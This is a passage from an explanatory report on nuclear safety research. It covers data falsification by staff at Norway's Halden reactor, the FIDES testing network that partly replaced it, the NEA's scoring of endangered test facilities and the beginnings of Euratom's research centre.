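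The investigators finished in June 2021. They had examined eight private projects for seven customers and found misconduct in five of the projects, which were for four customers. This was one more project than in the summary that the NRC received in 2020.

DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), the regulator's review of the case, describes how staff altered data in some projects. Instruments in the reactor produced electrical signals, usually in millivolts, and a program called the Test Fuel Data Bank converted them into temperatures and pressures. Staff added a step that adjusted the signals before the normal conversion, which made the results appear to meet the conditions in the contract. Ordinary users of the program could not see this step, and staff did not document it in the usual way. The control room used separate software, which the changes did not affect.

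In other projects, staff changed the equipment without telling the customer. The table combines DSA's findings with those of the journalist Ramsdal (2022), who identified several of the customers in *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA*.

| Customer | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AECL (Canada) | 1995–2016 | Direction of flow in a test loop |
| Mitsubishi (Japan) | 1999–2002 | Temperature data from a project on ageing reactor vessels |
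| Hitachi (Japan) | – | Data, to hide faults in equipment |
| EPRI (United States) | 1994–1997 | Position of valves in a fuel test |

EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, wanted to know what happens when water seeps into a fuel rod through a tiny crack. The valves that let in the water had to be within 50 millimetres of the rods. In an early test a valve failed after a few weeks, and IFE developed a better type. But to avoid another failure, staff instead put ordinary valves in the reactor hall, about 16 metres away. The investigators' notes describe one set of drawings for the customer, which left out the change, and another for IFE.

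Ramsdal treated these details as allegations because he could not confirm the investigators' final verdict on the EPRI project. DSA's later report supports them without naming EPRI, confirming that IFE moved a valve without telling the customer and, in at least one case, kept two sets of drawings.

In 1997 one of the changed set-ups leaked contaminated water, and staff received higher radiation doses when they dismantled it. The iodine-131 released was 5.7 per cent of the annual limit, about the same share as in the 2016 release. DSA found no sign that IFE had ever reported it.

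The investigators blamed IFE's poor finances in the early 1990s and its dependence on a few important customers. According to Ramsdal, each affected project had run into a technical problem. Admitting it could have meant a costly delay, compensation or a lost contract. DSA found that some managers at the time knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

IFE dates the misconduct to between 1995 and 2003, and its president said in 2024 that it "would not have happened today". But DSA found that the flow in the Canadian loop stayed reversed until 2016, so even if nobody made a new false claim after 2003, IFE left an old one uncorrected for another 13 years.

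### Did the false data make any power plant less safe?

Only the customers knew how they had used the results. Three of the four told IFE that the misconduct had not affected safety, because they had not used the results or had given them little weight. The fourth had not answered when DSA finished its review in October 2024. The NRC said it was confident that the American project had no consequences for power plants, and DSA reached a similar view of the Japanese projects based on documents from Japan's regulator.

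These assurances are reasonable evidence that no plant relied heavily on the data, but they are not fully independent, because a customer who had used false data in a safety case would have had to reopen it. At least one customer requested extra analyses, which IFE had to pay for.

False information about a test can also spread through publications. In 2021 EPRI was still charging $95,000 for a technical report based on the valve experiment, and Ramsdal found the test in a handbook on failed fuel. DSA told IFE to make sure the affected results were no longer available, but IFE cannot withdraw other people's publications.

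DSA found six breaches of Norwegian rules, including misuse of the licence, a weak safety culture and the failure to report the 1997 leak. On 29 October 2024 it filed a complaint with Økokrim, the authority that prosecutes economic and environmental crime. IFE had filed its own complaint in April 2020. IFE reports that Økokrim later dismissed both, so no court has tested the evidence. Økokrim reportedly saw no reasonable basis for an investigation, and most of the matters were presumably too old to prosecute.

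### Was the joint project affected?

The investigators found no evidence of misconduct in the multinational Halden project, based on spot checks, documents and interviews with IFE staff. They attributed this to full openness about results among the participating countries.

IFE's description of the finding has become stronger over time. In May 2020 IFE stated that the investigation had "not identified any misconduct" in the joint project. By 2024 it was saying that the investigation had clarified that there were no irregularities. Spot checks can support the 2020 statement, but not the later one.

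The finding is only partly independent. IFE hired the outside investigators who reached it. DSA judged their work appropriate, but its own review concentrated on the private contracts, and it attributes the conclusion about the joint project to the investigators. DSA also relied heavily on documents from IFE and could not rule out that it had missed something important.

Joint tests were probably less exposed to misconduct. Many organisations compared the results with their own codes, so several countries could question a strange measurement. IFE also had less reason to cheat in the joint programme if members accepted a failed test as part of research, whereas a private customer could demand compensation.

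But sharing results offers little protection against changes made before the results exist. Members who received converted temperatures could not have seen a hidden adjustment to the signals behind them. The EPRI case also weakens the investigators' explanation. EPRI was an associate member of the Halden project, and an international group of utilities, fuel suppliers and laboratories paid for and oversaw its valve test, but their oversight did not reveal that the valves were in the wrong place.

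Employees discovered the misconduct and reported it only after the experiments had ended. No customer or member is known to have discovered any of it, so there is too little evidence to conclude that shared oversight protected the joint work. A better test would be to search the data bank for every hidden adjustment and recalculate a random sample of joint results from the original signals, but DSA's report mentions no such check.

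### Cleaning up

IFE remained responsible for the closed reactor until 1 April 2025, when Norwegian Nuclear Decommissioning (NND), a state agency set up in 2018, took over. World Nuclear News' *Transfer of Halden licence completed* reports that NND's licence has no end date and allows NND to return used fuel to customers under existing agreements. The reactor still held fuel in October 2024.

According to IFE's *Historic transfer of nuclear facility* (2025), 125 employees moved to the agency and 100 stayed with the institute in Halden. The joint project continues there with research on people, technology and organisations. It had 19 member countries in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Norway’s Halden reactor takes first step toward decommissioning* (2025).

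The agency also took over a badly maintained storage pond for used fuel. IFE noticed problems there in November 2024 but did not alert DSA until 20 January 2025. DSA's *Several non-compliances uncovered in Halden, but the situation is less acute* (2025) lists nine breaches, including the late warning and slow progress on a 2018 order to improve the storage. The risk turned out to be lower than IFE first thought, but DSA still demanded immediate measures. Bellona filed a complaint, *Anmeldelse av IFE* (2025), which cites worn bolts as a sign of poor inspection. NND applied in May 2025 to take a temporary measure at the pond, and DSA has since approved it.

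World Nuclear News' *Norwegian state expedites Kjeller licence transfer* (2026) puts the cost of cleaning up Halden and IFE's other nuclear site, Kjeller, at NOK 33 to 57 billion over several decades. Even the lower figure is almost 80 times the joint programme's budget for 2012 to 2014. LOFT's members included decommissioning in their shared budget, but the Norwegian state will probably pay most of the cost at Halden. NND could take over Kjeller as early as 1 January 2027.

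## Has the FIDES framework replaced what Halden provided?

By 2026, FIDES had brought back some of what Halden offered, but mostly later than planned and with about a quarter of the money. Less than two weeks after IFE announced Halden's closure, regulators, fuel suppliers and operators of other test reactors met in Idaho to work out who could take over its experiments. They agreed that no single facility could, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Leads Effort to Fill Testing Void Created by Norwegian Reactor Shutdown* (2018). FIDES, which NEA members started in 2021, divides the work among several reactors.

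### What the closure took away

*Post-Halden Reactor Irradiation Testing for ATF* (Jensen, Wachs and colleagues, 2018) assessed how the loss of Halden affected an American programme on accident-tolerant fuels, which should withstand a loss of cooling for longer than ordinary fuel. Testing ordinary fuel requires mostly the same equipment.

They thought the biggest loss might be Halden's ten or so water loops, which reproduced the conditions of commercial reactors. All the other test reactors together had perhaps half as much capacity. Outside Russia, only the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho had a pumped loop for testing fuel rods under the conditions of a pressurised water reactor, and no facility offered those of a boiling water reactor. Halden's coolant ran at 240°C. Most research reactors stay below 100°C, which makes realistic conditions harder and more expensive to create.

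Halden had also been the only place in the western world that could simulate a loss-of-coolant accident inside a reactor. Its staff could change the power of a single fuel rod by surrounding it with a coil of helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and adjusting the gas pressure. In 2018 no other reactor was ready to run such power changes, though staff at the Belgian reactor BR2 expected it to be ready soon.

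Another loss was the ability to fit instruments into used fuel. Staff cut a rod to length, filled it with liquid carbon dioxide and froze it with liquid nitrogen, so they could drill a hole down the centre without disturbing the fragile fuel. They then inserted a thermocouple, refilled the rod with gas and welded it shut. The Danish laboratory Risø had developed this method and passed it to Halden in the early 1990s, when Risø's reactor was about to close. Idaho National Laboratory now wanted to learn it from Halden's staff.

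Jensen and colleagues worked at that laboratory and recommended its two reactors, ATR and TREAT, for much of the work. They had an interest in this conclusion, but representatives of most of the other reactors had checked their comparison. The Belgian representative at the July meeting also thought TREAT suited loss-of-coolant tests best.

### What arrived, and when

The assessment set or reported target dates for the main replacements.

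| What Halden offered | Proposed replacement | Target in 2018 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-coolant tests | New device in TREAT | 2021 | Built by 2023, commissioned with fresh fuel by late 2024 |
| Water loops | At least two new loops in ATR | 2022 | Design unfinished in 2023, tests still to come in July 2024 |
| Instruments in used rods | Hot cells in Idaho | Basic rebuilding by 2019, instruments by 2021 | Rebuilding of commercial fuel reported in 2024 |
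| Slow power rises | Refurbished capsule in BR2 | Early 2020 | Results of an instrument test presented in April 2026 |

TWIST, the new device in TREAT, took five years from concept to commissioning, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Fuels Campaign 2024 Accomplishments* (2024). The laboratory had to rearrange TREAT's core to make room for it. TWIST is a capsule of still water that holds a rod with 25 to 50 centimetres of fuel. Operators start an accident by opening a valve at the bottom, which drains the water into a tank. Sensors record the rod's temperature, pressure and swelling, and a microphone-like sensor detects when the cladding bursts.

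TWIST should heat the rod more realistically than the Halden tests did, because fission can bring it to accident temperatures. Halden relied partly on an electric heater, which some experts blamed for unusually large balloons in the cladding. But like the Halden tests, TWIST uses a single short rod, so it cannot show how neighbouring rods limit the swelling.

Work on the water loops went more slowly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Expanding ATR Loop Testing Capability* reports that by fiscal year 2023 the team had finished only the conceptual design, the 30 per cent stage, although some parts were further along. The team planned one loop for pressurised water and one for boiling water, and had to refurbish pumps, pipes and heat exchangers. In July 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-033107* still described the boiling water tests as a future experiment. The loops were therefore at least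 two years late. This delay probably matters more than the one at TREAT, because much of Halden's value came from watching fuel age over years, while TREAT produces short bursts of power.

### Several reactors in place of one

The NEA began discussing shared testing in January 2018, five months before Halden closed. Other large test reactors were also shutting down, including OSIRIS in France, JMTR in Japan and NRU in Canada. After three more meetings, members agreed on FIDES. The FIDES common fund pays part of the cost of each JEEP, and the core group contributes much of the rest.

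FIDES pays for experiments, while the owners remain responsible for their reactors and can serve other customers. A reactor in the network therefore need not depend on the joint programme for income, as Halden partly did. But the owners have other priorities. The US Navy uses much of ATR, for example, and the American accident-tolerant fuel programme already fills most of the reactor's one civilian loop.

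Sven van den Berghe of SCK CEN, which runs BR2, said in 2018 that the industry would "not put all its eggs in one basket again". The table shows how FIDES has spread its work across facilities. The funding figures cover both terms, from 2021 to 2027, and exclude what the core groups add. The dates come from the NEA's 2024 update of the agreement, and the status comes mainly from the members' meeting in April 2026.

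| JEEP | Reactor | Question | Planned dates | Common fund (€ million) | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2M | BR2, Belgium | How does a rod behave when its fuel starts to melt? | First test by summer 2023, later postponed | 6.15 | Instrument test completed |
| INCA | LVR-15, Czechia | How fast does cladding slowly deform under irradiation? | First series 2022–2023, second until February 2027 | 4.19 | First series irradiated |
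| HERA | TREAT, United States, and NSRR, Japan | Does high burn-up fuel survive a sudden power surge? | Four high burn-up tests, September 2024 to September 2025 | 4.15 | First high burn-up test in 2025 |
| LOC-HBu | TREAT, United States | How does high burn-up fuel break up in a loss-of-coolant accident? | Four tests, September 2024 to March 2026 | 2.86 | Comparison of calculations completed |
| ATOMIC | ATR, United States | How do new fuel materials change under irradiation? | In the reactor by September 2025 | 2.64 | First batch irradiated |
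| INCREASE | MIT reactor, United States | How fast does stressed steel relax in a reactor core? | Ready for the reactor by March 2025 | 2.56 | Under way |
| INCREASE-HFR | HFR, Netherlands | Do neutrons of other energies change the result? | Design by September 2026 | 0.59 | Under way |
| MCA-ATF | Temelín power plant, Czechia | How does coated cladding age in a power plant? | In the reactor from September 2025 to June 2028 | 0.55 | Under way |
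| HITEC | – | When do hot alloys break under load and irradiation? | Irradiation report by mid-2027 | 0.47 | Under way |

A network can run comparisons that a single reactor cannot. The two INCREASE series expose some of the same steels to the same temperature and load in different reactors, so researchers can see how much the mix of neutron energies affects the results. This resembles the counterpart tests at PKL and LSTF.

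ATOMIC probably made quick progress because ATR's staff had already tried its capsule method, in which small pieces of fuel reach a high burn-up in a fraction of the usual time. The longest delays are in the series that had to rebuild a capability Halden already had.

### HERA and the length of a power surge

HERA deals with an accident in which a control rod suddenly leaves the core. Power surges for a fraction of a second until the hotter fuel slows the chain reaction. The fuel pellets expand almost at once and press on the cladding from inside, which can crack it if it has become brittle.

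How fuel behaves during a power pulse depends partly on the pulse width, the time during which power stays above half of its peak. Earlier tests on high burn-up fuel, in Cabri and Japan's NSRR, mostly used pulses of 5 to 30 milliseconds, whereas 30 to 80 milliseconds would be more likely in a power plant. During a short pulse, the pellets expand while the cladding is still fairly cool and stiff, but a longer pulse gives heat time to reach the cladding and make it more ductile.

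A rough estimate shows why a few tens of milliseconds make a difference. Heat spreads through a wall of thickness L in a time of about

t ≈ L² / α

where α is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through a material. For zirconium alloy, α is about 7 square millimetres per second. A cladding wall 0.6 millimetres thick gives 0.36 / 7, or about 50 milliseconds. This is longer than the pulses in most of the earlier tests but within the range expected in a power plant.

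Most of the earlier tests also used older types of cladding with heavy corrosion, which makes cracking more likely. Both differences would make the fuel look weaker than modern fuel would be in a real accident, so safety limits based on those tests could be stricter than necessary. The American Nuclear Society's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025) quotes the counterargument that running fuel to higher burn-ups "also presents new unknowns".

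HERA's team therefore runs two kinds of test. One uses samples designed to isolate the effect of pulse width, which should help regulators decide how far the older data still apply. The other uses four high burn-up rods under more realistic pulses. Westinghouse provides used fuel. The other core members are the NRC, the US Department of Energy, IRSN and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

The first high burn-up test was due by September 2024 but took place about nine months late. The U.S. Department of Energy announced it in June 2025 in *National Lab Conducts First-Ever High Burnup U.S. Fuel Safety Test*. Under the 2024 schedule, HERA and LOC-HBu should together have completed eight high burn-up tests by March 2026. According to the NEA, members at the April meeting saw the results of the second such test at TREAT.

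Reactor time is probably not the main obstacle, because TREAT has averaged 20 fuel tests a year since it restarted in 2017. Used fuel is much harder to prepare than fresh fuel, as staff must cut, rebuild and load the rods by remote control.

### P2M and the start of melting

In P2M, operators raise a fuel rod's power slowly, in steps, until the centre of the fuel, its hottest part, begins to melt. Safety rules generally do not allow fuel to melt in normal operation or during minor disturbances. If plant operators know the margin to melting more precisely, they can change power more freely without bringing the fuel too close to melting.

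For a solid pellet that produces heat evenly, the power per metre of rod, q, depends on the conductivity λ and on the temperatures at the surface and centre of the pellet:

q = 4π × ∫ λ dT, from surface to centre

Halden's conductivity formula implies that fresh fuel with a surface at 500°C would reach 2,800°C at its centre, and start to melt, at about 79 kilowatts per metre. At a burn-up of 50 megawatt-days per kilogram, this falls by 20 per cent to about 63 kilowatts per metre. But Halden's thermocouples only worked up to about 1,600°C, so the hottest part of the calculation is an extrapolation. The calculation also ignores changes in the melting point and the greater share of heat that used pellets produce near the rim. P2M should show how far off such estimates are.

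The team planned to work up to melting in stages. It would first practise handling with a steel dummy, then irradiate a rod with tungsten pellets instead of fuel, then a high burn-up rod without melting it. It would then melt a small amount of fuel, and a larger amount in a final test. A thermocouple in the centre of the fuel and a pressure sensor in the rod should also show the temperature at which the fuel begins to release gas. The early part of the power rise is similar to that in two earlier Halden tests, IFA-700 and IFA-720, and the later part goes further.

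P2M's schedule has slipped by about two years. The team originally planned to irradiate a rod by summer 2023. In 2024 it expected to report on the tungsten rod that autumn and on the first small melt by March 2026. The P2M results at the April 2026 meeting came from a test to qualify the instruments, probably the one with the tungsten rod. The larger melt has moved to the term that starts in April 2027. P2M receives more from the common fund than any other JEEP, but by its fifth year it had not reported melting any fuel.

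### A quarter of Halden's money

FIDES has a common fund of about €27 million for six years, or €4.5 million a year. Halden's joint programme cost about €17 million a year from 2012 to 2014 (at about eight kroner to the euro), nearly four times as much.

That comparison is unfair to FIDES, partly because it omits the core groups' money and work. The NEA includes these when it values the programme for 2024 to 2027 at about €30 million, or €10 million a year. A comparable total for Halden would include its private contracts, which brought its income to about €37 million a year. FIDES again comes to roughly a quarter of Halden's total, and inflation since 2014 makes the real share smaller.

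Halden's income also had to support a whole reactor, so only part of it paid for experiments. FIDES members use reactors that someone else maintains. The US Department of Energy's fuel programme, for instance, developed TWIST and the new loops for ATR. By this reasoning, FIDES gives its members more testing per euro than Halden did, as long as the owners keep covering these costs.

Halden's figures also include its control-room research, which did not need a reactor. This research continues outside FIDES as an NEA joint project, the Halden Human-Technology-Organisation (HTO) Project.

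The common fund spends about €24.2 million on the nine JEEPs. Half of this goes to series based at American reactors, and 40 per cent to the two in Idaho.

### Old reactors and difficult journeys

FIDES uses several reactors, whereas Halden had one, but most types of test still depend on a single reactor. Loss-of-coolant tests depend on TREAT and slow power rises on BR2. If either reactor closed, the others could not quickly take over, as the delays since 2018 have shown. Sudden power surges are better covered, because TREAT, Cabri and NSRR can all produce them.

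Many of the reactors are also as old as Halden. TREAT first ran in 1959, the same year as Halden, though it stood idle from 1994 to 2017. BR2 and the Dutch HFR date from the early 1960s and ATR from 1967. An old reactor can keep running if its owner can pay for new parts. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor prepares for restart* describes an overhaul of ATR in which staff replaced the components that neutrons damage most, particularly the beryllium reflectors around the core. ATR's work for the Navy gives its owner a strong reason to pay for such repairs, whereas IFE had no comparable customer.

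The largest planned addition in Europe is the Jules Horowitz Reactor in southern France. CEA has been building it since 2007 and originally planned to start it in the mid-2010s. In 2018 Jensen and colleagues already thought it would arrive too late for the first accident-tolerant fuels. None of the nine JEEPs uses it. The INCA team plans to transfer its method for measuring cladding to the new reactor, and its work keeps the skill in use until then.

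Spreading the work also means moving irradiated fuel more often. Halden regularly exchanged fuel with the laboratories at Kjeller and Studsvik, both fairly close by. In P2M, each rod travels from France to Belgium for the test and back for examination. International shipments are expensive and take a long time to arrange, and not every laboratory can handle every type of transport cask. Some European facilities also hesitate to accept unusual fuels because they have no agreed way to dispose of them.

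For these reasons, Jensen and colleagues recommended a separate group of facilities on each continent, with the American group centred on ATR and TREAT. Having two groups would also give some protection if another facility closed. But FIDES has not yet duplicated the loss-of-coolant tests or the slow power rises across two groups.

Politics can also stop a shipment. In 2018 Idaho was refusing even small research quantities of used commercial fuel because the Department of Energy had failed to start a waste treatment plant on time. Without such fuel, TREAT could not have run the tests that were supposed to replace Halden's. By late 2024 the laboratory had received and unloaded rods from the Byron power plant in Illinois.

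### What happens after March 2027?

After the agreement ends on 31 March 2027, members may complete work they have already started, and the same rules will apply. Each report is funded from the term to which the agreement assigns it, however late the work is done. INCA's examinations, for example, are due to continue until December 2029 with money from the current term.

New work under FIDES requires a new term of the framework. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *A look inside a robust platform for fuel and materials research* (2024) reports that members invited presentations from three more facilities that could be added. The board has also chosen a programme for the new term, which suggests that members expect FIDES to continue, though every party still has to approve an extension of the agreement.

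If the members failed to agree, the longest experiments would be the worst affected. Funding for the current term covers making the rod for P2M's larger melting test and planning the test, but not running it. MCA-ATF's current budget covers irradiating its cladding samples at Temelín, but not the examinations planned for 2028 to 2032. The members would then own highly irradiated samples but have no joint money to examine them.

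## How does the NEA decide which threatened facilities to save?

NEA members set up FIDES in response to test facility closures. The NEA's safety committee, the CSNI, has tried since the 1990s to spot them in advance. Every few years it asks a group of senior experts which test facilities member countries need, which of those facilities may soon shut down and what the committee should do.

The first group started work in 1992. By November 1995, according to the foreword of the NEA's *Nuclear safety research in OECD countries* (1997), the committee worried that countries were dismantling old facilities while important new ones lacked international support. In 1997 it asked another group to name specific facilities and propose ways of keeping them. For efficiency, this group included only the countries with the largest research programmes. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*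 (2001) summarises the group's advice.

Two more reviews followed. The SFEAR group (Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors) wrote the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2007), which has the same main title but explains its method in far more detail. The group's successor, SFEAR2, wrote the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021).

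### How the 2007 group scored a facility

The SFEAR group first listed open safety questions in five fields that are specific to nuclear power. These included 5 questions in fuel, 18 in severe accidents and 14 in thermal-hydraulics, the study of how water and steam carry heat. The group then matched each question with the facilities that could help answer it. It considered only facilities that cost more than $1 million a year to run or more than $2 million to replace, because smaller ones should not need international money.

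For each question, the experts gave three ratings and converted them into points.

| Rating | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: importance of the question for safety | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| K: existing knowledge about it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| F: how much the facility could contribute | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

They multiplied the three numbers and added up the results for all the questions that a facility could address:

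score = Σ (R × K × F)

A facility therefore scores highest when it can help answer an important question about which little is known. Scores are comparable only within a field, so they cannot be used to judge whether a fuel reactor deserves funding more than a cooling loop.

The score excludes costs, but the group considered replacement cost separately, along with the facility's versatility, whether another facility could do the same work and when its host planned to stop operating it. The group then recommended that the CSNI either act within one or two years or monitor the facility in the longer term.

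### PANDA, step by step

PANDA, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, is a set of very large connected vessels that staff can fill with steam, air and helium to study how gases mix and how a reactor loses heat without pumps. In 2007 the group estimated that PANDA cost $1–2 million a year to run and would cost more than $10 million to replace. SETH, the joint project using it, was due to end in 2006, and the institute had no plans beyond that.

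The group's ratings for PANDA in thermal-hydraulics give these products.

| Safety question | R | K | F | R × K × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do cooling systems without pumps work as designed? | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| How reliably do water and steam circulate by themselves? | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| When do hot and cold fluid form separate layers? | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Where do changing temperatures wear out pipes? | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
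| How do accidents develop during a shutdown? | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | | 1.85 |

The published score is 1.9, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. PANDA also scored 1.0 as a severe accident facility, because it can show how hydrogen spreads through a containment. One of the ratings behind that score was medium for existing reactors and high for new designs with passive cooling, and only the high rating produces a score of 1.0.

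The only other large model of a whole boiling water reactor system was PUMA in the United States, which scored 1.6 and was also in danger. The group considered it essential to keep one of the two. It preferred PANDA, which was larger, more expensive to replace and useful in two fields. It recommended a new joint project there.

A high score did not guarantee such a recommendation. PKL, the German cooling loop, scored 2.9 and was on the same list of facilities in danger, but the group recommended no immediate action because Japan's LSTF could do similar work and seemed secure. In France, VULCANO scored 1.2 and MISTRA 0.7. Both were in danger and would have cost more than $10 million to replace, but the group proposed a joint project only for MISTRA, which complemented THAI, a German facility for hydrogen tests.

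These choices are sensible, but they mean the experts' judgement mattered more than the arithmetic. Adding up points also favours versatile facilities over specialised ones. A Canadian rig called MTF was the only facility listed for one question about heavy water reactors, yet it scored 0.2, partly because the question was already fairly well understood.

The conclusions were the experts' personal views. Experts from host countries know the facilities best, but they have an interest in keeping them open. Publishing the ratings at least lets outsiders check them.

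SFEAR2 did not repeat the scoring. It judged that the open questions had changed little and assumed that nearly all of them were of medium or high importance. It looked mainly at facilities that would cost more than €5 million to replace. This saved work, but it makes the group's choices harder to check.

A separate NEA task group, TAREF, assessed facilities for high-temperature gas-cooled reactors and sodium-cooled fast reactors. SFEAR2 included TAREF's evaluations mainly as information for designers and researchers, and focused its advice on water-cooled reactors. The NEA's nuclear science committee did its own review, *Research and Test Facilities Required in Nuclear Science and Technology* (2009), and opened a public database of facilities in February 2008.

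### Did the advice save facilities?

The table compares the advice with what happened next. The outcomes come mainly from the 2021 update.

| Facility | Advice | Joint projects that followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA (Switzerland) | Keep (2001 and 2007) | SETH, SETH-2, HYMERES-1 and 2 | Open in 2021, again at risk |
| PKL (Germany) | Keep (2001), monitor (2007) | SETH, then its own series | Open in 2021, again at risk |
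| LSTF (Japan) | Monitor (2007) | ROSA, ROSA-2 | Open in 2021, again at risk |
| SPES | Keep (2001) | None, because the host gave no support | – |
| RASPLAV (Russia) | Keep (2001) | MASCA | Active in 2007 |
| MACE (United States) | Keep (2001) | MCCI | Later project planned a new facility with some of its parts |
| QUENCH (Germany) | Keep if Germany could propose useful tests (2007) | QUENCH-ATF | Open in 2021 |
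| THAI (Germany), VERDON (France) | Monitor (2007) | Several, including THEMIS and ESTER | Open in 2021, at risk |
| Phebus (France) | Keep, with France taking the lead (2007) | None | Closed |
| Halden (Norway) | Monitor (2007) | Its existing project continued | Closed in 2018 |
| NRU (Canada) | Monitor (2007) | None | Closed in 2018 |
| JMTR (Japan) | Monitor (2007) | None | Closed |
| RD-14M, LSCF (Canada) | Monitor (2007) | None | Closed |
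| CTF (Canada), COMET (Germany) | Listed as in danger, no rescue proposed (2007) | None | Closed |
| PSB-VVER, MIR (Russia) | Monitor (2007) | One at PSB-VVER | Members lost access |
| OSIRIS (France) | Not on the list of critical facilities (2007) | None | Closed |

The NEA credits the 2001 advice with preserving five key facilities between 2000 and 2006. Even so, about 35 per cent of the facilities that the 2001 report listed in the five nuclear fields closed within roughly six years, or about 7 per cent a year. The NEA's 2021 update summarises what happened to 21 facilities named in 2007. Seven had closed after about 13 years, or about 3 per cent a year.

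The slower rate is encouraging but does not prove that the advice worked. The first figure covers all the listed facilities, while the second covers those that experts had singled out, and hosts would have kept many of those longer anyway. The summary also leaves out JMTR, which was on the critical list and closed, and MISTRA, for which the group had proposed a joint project.

Of the seven closed facilities, only Halden had a joint project. This could mean that joint projects protect facilities, but hosts also tend to propose projects for the facilities they want to keep. LSTF is better evidence that joint projects help, because the CSNI started the first ROSA project when the loop was in danger of closing, and members ran experiments there for years afterwards.

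The experts rarely overlooked an important facility. OSIRIS is the clearest case in the table of a large reactor that closed without being on the critical list, although the 2007 group knew that its planned operation ended in 2014. More often, the experts recognised a facility's value but misjudged the risk that it would close. They gave Halden the second-highest score in the fuel field and warned that Europe's test reactors were 40 to 50 years old, but they recorded Halden's planned operation as "indefinite" and recommended no immediate action for it.

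The 2007 group had advised the CSNI to prepare contingency plans for losing a facility. There seems to have been no such plan for Halden, since talks on shared testing began only months before the closure.

Political risk was harder to foresee. In 2021, SFEAR2 listed the Russian reactor MIR among those that could take over some of Halden's work, but members have since lost access to MIR.

### What the CSNI cannot do

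The CSNI can publish its members' shared view, as it did in the NEA's *CSNI Collective Statement on Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2008), but every recommendation depends on the host country being willing to pay a large part of the cost. As the 2007 group wrote, the committee "does not intend to serve as host country for facility preservation". National decisions closed Phebus, Halden, NRU and the Canadian loop RD-14M.

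The most expensive facilities are therefore the hardest to help. Phebus scored 2.3, the highest of the severe accident facilities in danger. But the group thought it impractical for the CSNI to organise a joint programme there, because experiments cost too much and took too long to prepare. The group left the task to the French authorities, who did not find enough foreign partners.

The cost categories were too broad to show the size of this problem. Any facility that cost more than $2 million a year to run counted as "high", including Halden, whose joint programme alone later cost about €17 million a year. By contrast, the group estimated PKL's running cost at $1–2 million a year. The PKL-2 project had a budget of roughly €1 million a year, so members could realistically keep such a loop in use for the length of a project.

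A joint project usually protects a facility only while the project lasts. PANDA was in short-term danger in 2001, 2007 and 2021, because each joint project only postponed the problem. PKL and LSTF were also listed as endangered again. In 2024 the NEA expected PKL to close that year and LSTF to follow in the near future.

Falling budgets also led the committee to lower its goals. The 2001 group wanted to keep thermal-hydraulic facilities for each major reactor type in North America, Europe and Asia. Six years later its successors considered this impractical and aimed for at least one facility per reactor type worldwide. If only one remains, members cannot run a counterpart test in a second loop, and they have no replacement if the host withdraws.

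The NEA now wants to plan for groups of facilities instead of rescuing them one at a time. In 2024 it suggested extending the FIDES approach to thermal-hydraulics and other fields, starting with meetings where owners say which facilities they will keep open. This could give members earlier warning of closures, but only if owners are frank about their finances. The approach would also need long-term funding, which NEA members have seldom promised.

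### Saving the data when the facility closes

Preserving measurements costs far less than running a reactor. The 2007 group left data preservation to other parts of the NEA, but Halden's closure led SFEAR2 to recommend that each joint project plan how to preserve its data and send a copy of the primary data to the NEA. SFEAR2 also recommended that the CSNI's working groups identify the most important older datasets and choose a way to keep each one.

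The NEA Data Bank keeps the results of most joint projects and distributes computer codes. The agency has put considerable effort into collecting Halden's records and arranging access to them.

The NEA wants data packages to include raw and processed measurements, along with technical reports that explain them, because later users need more than a table of final results. With the raw data, analysts can check for hidden adjustments like those at Halden. They also need exact descriptions of the equipment, such as which way each pipe break faced in the PKL and LSTF tests.

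Some data belong to companies or fall under export controls. The NEA still collects these data so that they are not lost when a laboratory closes, but it limits who may receive them.

Old measurements can validate a new code only if they include the quantities the code calculates. According to the NEA, the many earlier tests on single processes are a sound basis for traditional reactor codes but are insufficient for codes that calculate flow in several dimensions. Many facilities still running in 2007 had too few instruments to check the most detailed codes. Old data also cannot show how a new cladding behaves in an accident.

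Skills are harder to preserve than data. In 2004 the CSNI started THICKET, a seminar held every four years at which experienced specialists teach younger ones about thermal-hydraulics (NEA). Such a seminar helps analysts use old results, but it cannot train the crew of a test loop, who need to practise on the equipment.

An owner can put a facility on standby instead of closing it. KROTOS, a French facility for studying what happens when molten fuel meets water, stayed on standby after the 2001 review while experts worked out which experiments were still needed. They later recommended new tests there. Standby preserves the equipment at a lower cost than full operation, but the longer it lasts, the fewer people remain who know how to run the experiments.

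## What happens when an international body owns the test facilities itself?

The NEA depends on host countries to keep test facilities open. Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, and all EU members now belong to it. Unlike the NEA, Euratom set up its own research centre and pays for it from a common budget, so it must also pay to dismantle the centre's old nuclear plants.

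### A research centre set up by treaty

Article 8 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to establish a Joint Nuclear Research Centre, which may work at separate sites. Under Article 7, the Council of member states' ministers must approve the research programme unanimously, for no more than five years at a time. The money comes from the Community's own budget.

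The centre is now the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and most of its work is unrelated to nuclear power. Its nuclear sites are at Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands. According to EU Monitor, about 550 people carry out or support its nuclear research.

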